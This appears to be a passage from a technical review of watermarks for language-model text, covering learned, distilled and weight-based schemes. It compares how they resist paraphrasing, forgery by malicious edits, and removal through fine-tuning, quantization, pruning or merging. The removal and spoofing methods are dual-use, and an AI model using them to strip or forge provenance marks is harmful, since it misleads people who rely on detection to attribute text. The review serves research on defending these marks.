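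The evaluation lacks a simple test, which is to apply the same substitutions and paraphrases to the human texts and count the false alarms at the same detection threshold. False alarms would stay rare if the detector is responding to the watermark, but become common if it is responding to the alteration. Random tokens are unusual in real writing, but many people run their own work through paraphrasing tools, and a detector that responds to paraphrasing would attribute that work to the watermarked model.

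Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) have since run this test on other detectors in *LLM Self-Recognition*. They mark text by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during generation, then train a classifier to recognise the result. Their method resisted DIPPER well when they paraphrased only the generated text. Its accuracy fell slightly when they paraphrased the human text too, while the accuracy of KGW's green-token count hardly changed.

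The rate of false positives on paraphrased text varies between studies. The detector of te Lintelo and colleagues flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased innocent texts, close to its intended false-positive rate of 1%. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%. That study is small and its watermarks were weak, since KGW's detector found only 30% of the unaltered watermarked texts.

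### Rewarding neutral scores on altered text

An, Liu and colleagues faced the same danger in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025; presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026), and changed their training to counter it. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a smaller "mapping model" that chooses a green list to suit a text's meaning. The language model then paraphrases the text while favouring green tokens. To check a text, the detector runs the mapping model on it and measures how strongly the text favours green tokens.

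During training, each watermarked text also appears in three altered versions: a paraphrase, a version with the sentiment reversed, and a version with hate speech inserted. The watermark should survive the paraphrase but disappear after the two malicious edits, so that nobody can pass off the result as the model's own output. The reward is

R = D(w) + D(w_para) − D(w_sent) − D(w_hate) − Σ |D(u) − 0.5|

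Here w is the watermarked text, the subscripts mark its altered versions, and D is the detection score, which An and colleagues describe as the average probability that the text's tokens are green. (Their printed formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which could never reach 0.5.) The sum runs over the unwatermarked text and its three altered versions. The mapping model's reward falls if the score of any of these four texts moves away from the neutral value of 0.5, so recognising an alteration no longer increases the reward.

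To test this penalty, An and colleagues trained a second mapping model without the terms for altered unwatermarked text. They then altered 200 unwatermarked news texts in the same three ways and measured how well the detector distinguished the altered versions from the originals. No text contained a watermark, so the AUC should have been 0.5. Without the penalty, it was high for paraphrases and close to zero for the two malicious edits, so the mapping model had learned to detect the edits themselves. With the penalty, all three values moved closer to 0.5. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an alteration detector with suitable training data, although the system differs from that of Xu, Yao and Liu.

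The full method also detects paraphrased text well. Across two language models and two datasets, its AUC after paraphrasing is between 0.951 and 1.0, compared with 0.674 to 0.780 for KGW. However, in three of the four cases the AUC is higher after paraphrasing than before, so the penalty may have only reduced the problem.

### Forged watermarks

Spoofing means producing text that a detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. An attacker can work out the watermark's rule and imitate it, or take watermarked text and change a few words to make it harmful.

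An and colleagues tested the second approach. A high AUC is a bad result here, because it means the detector still attributes the maliciously edited text to the model. KGW has an AUC between 0.940 and 0.993 after a change of sentiment and at least 0.991 after hate speech is inserted. Their own method has an AUC between 0.252 and 0.373 for sentiment and below 0.05 for hate speech. These values are below 0.5 by design, because the reward pushes down the scores of malicious versions.

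Xu and colleagues tested neither approach. Their watermark has no explicit rule, which might make it harder to imitate but doesn't prevent someone from editing genuine output. Adversarial training probably makes such editing easier, because it teaches the detector to attribute a text to the model even when half of the tokens come from elsewhere. If the detector also reacts to paraphrasing itself, an attacker could trigger it with a paraphrased human text, without using the watermarked model.

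Gloaguen and colleagues argue that spoofing is not a fundamental issue for models with public weights. Forged text harms a company because readers believe its service wrote the text. Once anyone can run the model and get around its safety training, anyone can produce harmful text with a genuine watermark, so a forgery adds little harm. This argument covers only the developer's reputation. A student whose own essay is attributed to the model by a detector faces the same risk whether the weights are public or private.

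## Fine-tuning, merging and the attempt to reproduce the method

People who download a model's weights can fine-tune the model on their own data, quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits), prune it (set some weights to zero) or merge it with another model by combining their weights. Gloaguen and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich, point to almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that people commonly publish edited versions. They call a watermark durable if a detector still finds it in new text from the altered model.

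Xu and colleagues designed their watermark so that a developer can release the model without an unmarked version. In their 2024 paper, they report no test of whether the watermark survives further training, and in the closing discussion they call it "unclear" whether an old detector would still work after the weights change. They also ask whether a detector trained for one model would recognise others from the same family. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version does not mention a fine-tuning test either.

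### Two unsuccessful attempts to train the watermark

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the durability of existing watermarks for open models on Llama2-7B, one of the two models that Xu, Yao and Liu had used. They left out the reinforcement-learning method because they were "unable to train it to a sufficient text quality". They give no settings, scores or sample texts for this attempt, so the problem may have been the method or only their settings. It is also unclear whether the original watermarked model would have met their standard. The watermarked models they accepted had median perplexities between 6.6 and 9.7, but Xu and colleagues did not explain the scale of their Llama2-7B figures, so the results cannot be compared.

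*MarkTune* reports a different failure and leaves the method out of its comparisons because the watermark "failed to achieve nontrivial detection under multinomial sampling", which means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This is surprising, since in the original tests even a detector paired with an unaltered Llama2-7B had an AUC of 0.996 on news text. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. All the *MarkTune* experiments run detection without the prompt, which the learned detector takes as an input. Xu and colleagues also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, while *MarkTune*'s default setting has no such limit. *MarkTune* gives no detection scores for the failed attempt, so neither explanation can be checked.

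One group could not get good enough text, and the other could not get a detectable signal. Both problems could arise if the detection reward and the quality penalty are hard to balance. Bakshi and colleagues make this criticism, calling the method's joint training objective complex and hard to tune.

A control experiment in *MarkTune* shows how hard it can be to balance detection and text quality. *MarkTune* trained an unmarked model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning to raise a detection score, using a fixed statistical test instead of a learned detector. With a weak quality penalty, the test caught 95.2% of the model's texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but perplexity rose from 4.92 to 6.21 and the share of repeated three-token sequences rose from 4% to 16%. A penalty ten times as strong lowered perplexity to 5.01 but also reduced detection to 81.2%. The balance is harder to achieve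 in Xu and colleagues' method because their detector also changes during training.

Neither attempt is a replication study, which would report the settings and how quality and detection changed during training. The two failures are therefore weak evidence that the method cannot work, but better evidence that it is difficult to use, since both groups trained other watermarks into models of similar size without this trouble.

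### How other watermarks survive changes to the weights

Gloaguen and colleagues could not measure how durable this watermark is because they had no usable model trained with the method. The closest evidence comes from their tests of other watermarks embedded in model weights.

In the distillation scheme of Gu and colleagues, a "student" model learns to produce a decoding-time watermark without the special sampling program. The version in the ETH tests minimises

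E[ Σ KL( f(p_o(·|x_<t)), p_θ(·|x_<t) ) ]

p_o and p_θ are the next-token probabilities of the original model and the student, and f applies the watermark to p_o (for KGW, by raising the probabilities of green tokens). The sum runs over the positions t in a training text. After training, the student generates more green tokens without f, and the ordinary KGW detector can count them.

GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, needs no training, only the secret noise ξ that the developer adds to some of the weights. The detector scores a text y by computing

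ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_o(y)⟩ / ( σ · ‖∇ log p_o(y)‖ )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the gradient ∇ log p_o(y) is the direction in which changing the weights would make the text more probable under the original model. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how well the gradient aligns with the noise, and the division puts the result on a standard scale.

The ETH group altered each watermarked Llama2-7B, had it write 100 news continuations of 200 tokens, and set the detector to a false positive rate of 5%. The table gives the true positive rate for some of these changes. A value of 0.05 means the detector does no better than chance. With 100 texts, values near 0.5 are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

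| Change to the model | Distilled KGW | Distilled EXP | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Pruning of half the weights (GBLM) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Merging, 30% of the way to the original | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Merging, halfway to the original | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
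| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

Quantization and pruning do little harm to the watermark because they are meant to make a model smaller without changing its output, and the watermark is part of that output. Fine-tuning is meant to change the output, and it moves the model's probabilities towards those of the new training text, which contains no watermark.

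Merging with the original model weakens the watermark because the original has none. Gloaguen and colleagues regard this as a harsher test than most real merges, which would usually combine models descended from the watermarked release. Merging with the original also requires its weights, which are public for Llama2-7B but would be private if a developer released only the watermarked version of a model.

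The table shows detection on news text, where fine-tuning on maths appears to weaken the watermarks less than fine-tuning on web text does. When the ETH group had the models fine-tuned on maths answer maths questions, none of the watermarks was durable. This matters because people who fine-tune a model for one subject mostly use it for that subject.

### Attempts at more durable watermarks

Longer distillation helps the watermark survive fine-tuning to some extent. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled KGW into GPT-2, a small older model, using either about 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both models on web text for 2,500 steps. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 47% of texts from the model with the shorter distillation and 63% from the model with the longer one. After fine-tuning on maths, the figures were 48% and 81%, compared with 91% for a model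 trained from the start on only watermarked text. In a separate series of runs, however, the watermark survived better in a model distilled for 20,000 steps than in models distilled for longer.

MarkTune begins with weaker GaussMark noise than GaussMark would normally need, and then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the signal. It maximises

E[ ψ(y) ] − λ · L

where ψ is the GaussMark score of the model's own text and L is a penalty for poor quality. By default, L measures how badly the model predicts human-written text. Xu and colleagues instead penalise departures from the original model, and *MarkTune* gives a reason to avoid this: a watermark has to move the model away from the original, so the penalty works directly against the reward. With such a penalty, MarkTune detected 79.6% of texts, hardly more than GaussMark's 78.8% at similar quality. Its default penalty raised this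 to 96.4% with slightly better perplexity.

*MarkTune* also measured how well the signal survives LoRA fine-tuning on web text. The next table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for its standard version and for the two control models from the earlier experiment, which began reinforcement learning without GaussMark noise.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 300 steps | 900 steps | 1,500 steps |
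|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 89.2% | 78.4% | 73.0% |
| No initial noise, weak penalty | 95.2% | 81.4% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| No initial noise, strong penalty | 81.2% | 69.8% | 52.2% | 38.4% |

After 1,500 steps, MarkTune keeps about three quarters of its initial detection rate and the control models keep about half. The controls are closer to the method of Xu, Yao and Liu, which also starts from an unmarked model and creates the whole signal through reinforcement learning. This is a reason to expect poor durability from their watermark, although the controls, unlike their method, used a fixed statistical test as the reward.

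Full fine-tuning of the finished MarkTune model remains untested. *MarkTune* fully fine-tuned a Qwen model with unusually strong GaussMark noise, and detection fell from 97.0% to 72.6% after 1,000 steps. Detection fell much faster for GaussMark in the ETH tests, but the model and training settings differed, and the stronger noise in *MarkTune* had raised perplexity from 4.92 to 5.79.

Quantization also looks more harmful at a strict threshold. Storing the MarkTune model's weights in 8 bits lowered detection from 96.4% to 75.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. Merging the MarkTune model halfway with the original model lowered detection to 58.4%. The ETH group used a more lenient threshold of 5%, which may have hidden some of the damage in its quantization tests.

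Xue and colleagues come closer to the approach of Xu, Yao and Liu, because they train the generator and the detection rule together. They noticed that a distilled model only partly learns KGW's preference for green tokens, while the detector still tests for the original rule. In their example, the AUC was 0.99 for the model with the decoding-time watermark and 0.84 for its student. Their method, OpenMark, adapts the rule to what the student can learn. A small network reads roughly the last ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a preference between −1 and 1. The teacher is the original model with these preferences added to its logits. The student learns to match the teacher, and the small network learns preferences that the student can match more easily. Further loss terms stop the network from making the task trivial by setting all its preferences to zero. The detector's score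 is the average preference for the tokens in the text.

OpenMark also prepares the model for later fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues found that a watermark fades mainly because the new training text contains many tokens that the rule disfavours. They therefore add a penalty during watermark training:

β · [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α · g) ]

L_anti measures how poorly the model imitates a teacher with reversed preferences, and g is the direction in which changing the weights raises L_anti fastest. Subtracting α · g moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The difference in brackets measures how much that step would help the model unlearn the watermark, so keeping it small should make the watermark fade more slowly.

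They tested OpenMark on Llama3-8B against three distilled watermarks, two of them based on KGW. At a false positive rate of 5%, OpenMark's detection rate fell from 0.99 to 0.70 after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths and to 0.37 after 1,500. The best competitor's rate was 0.48 after 300 steps and 0.23 after 1,500. OpenMark's lead was smaller on programming data, with rates of 0.71 against 0.65 after 300 steps and 0.39 against 0.30 after 1,500. When the watermarked models were merged halfway with the original, OpenMark's detection rate was 0.57 and the best competitor's was 0.34. The comparison did not include GaussMark.

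These gains hold only within the same set of tests. In the ETH tests, plain distilled KGW still had a detection rate of 0.75 after 500 steps on maths, higher than OpenMark's after 300. The base models, watermark strengths and training settings differed, so this comparison does not show that distilled KGW is more durable. Despite these gains, OpenMark detected only 17% of texts after 1,500 steps on maths in Xue and colleagues' tests, at a 1% false positive rate.

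OpenStamp, the watermark of Bakshi and colleagues, changes only the model's last layer, where a matrix U turns the internal state h into logits. The developer replaces U with U + GSP. The matrix P maps h into a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together, S uses the result to select from a fixed set of green lists, and G raises the logits of the tokens on the selected lists. The selection is soft, so several lists can be partly active at once. Bakshi and colleagues report that this watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier watermarks for open models. The original last layer must stay private, so the scheme cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

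### When the detector is a language model

Fine-tuning weakens these watermarks mainly because any signal in a model's probabilities can fade when new training changes them. The same is true of the learned watermark. It may be especially vulnerable to fine-tuning on human writing, because its detector was trained to give human text low scores, and the model's scores would tend to fall as it came to write more like people.

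The short training of the original models adds to this concern. For the news task, Llama2-7B trained on 5,000 examples of 128 tokens, or about 640,000 tokens, while even the brief distillation in the GPT-2 experiment used about 40 million. These numbers are not strictly comparable because reinforcement learning and distillation train a model differently, but the GPT-2 results suggest that a watermark lasts longer when the model has been trained longer to produce it.

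On the other hand, the learned detector, which does not depend on one fixed rule, may rely on many habits of wording and content, some of which could survive training on an unrelated subject. OpenMark's results also suggest that a signal lasts longer when the model and the detection rule have adapted to each other, although OpenMark also uses a penalty designed for durability, which Xu and colleagues' method lacks. Some habits, however, would be easy to lose. For example, if the detector for the safety task relies partly on phrases that call a question inappropriate, it could fail once a user has trained the model to answer such questions.

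The learned watermark could also appear to survive when it is gone, because the detector never learned to reject the original model's text. If someone merged the watermarked model with the original, KGW's detection rate would fall towards the false positive rate as the original's share grew, but the learned detector might keep flagging the text even if only the original model remained.

A developer can retrain the detector after updating its own model. It can also do so for any public derivative by collecting some of that derivative's text, but not for private ones. GaussMark's detector does not need retraining in any of these cases because it always compares the text with the same noise and original model, although the signal may have weakened.

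To measure how durable the learned watermark is, researchers would need to fine-tune both the watermarked and the original model on the same data, then run the old detector on text from each. If the detector flagged only text from the watermarked model, the watermark would have survived. If it flagged text from both, it would be responding to features of the model family, and if it flagged neither, fine-tuning would have removed whatever it relied on.
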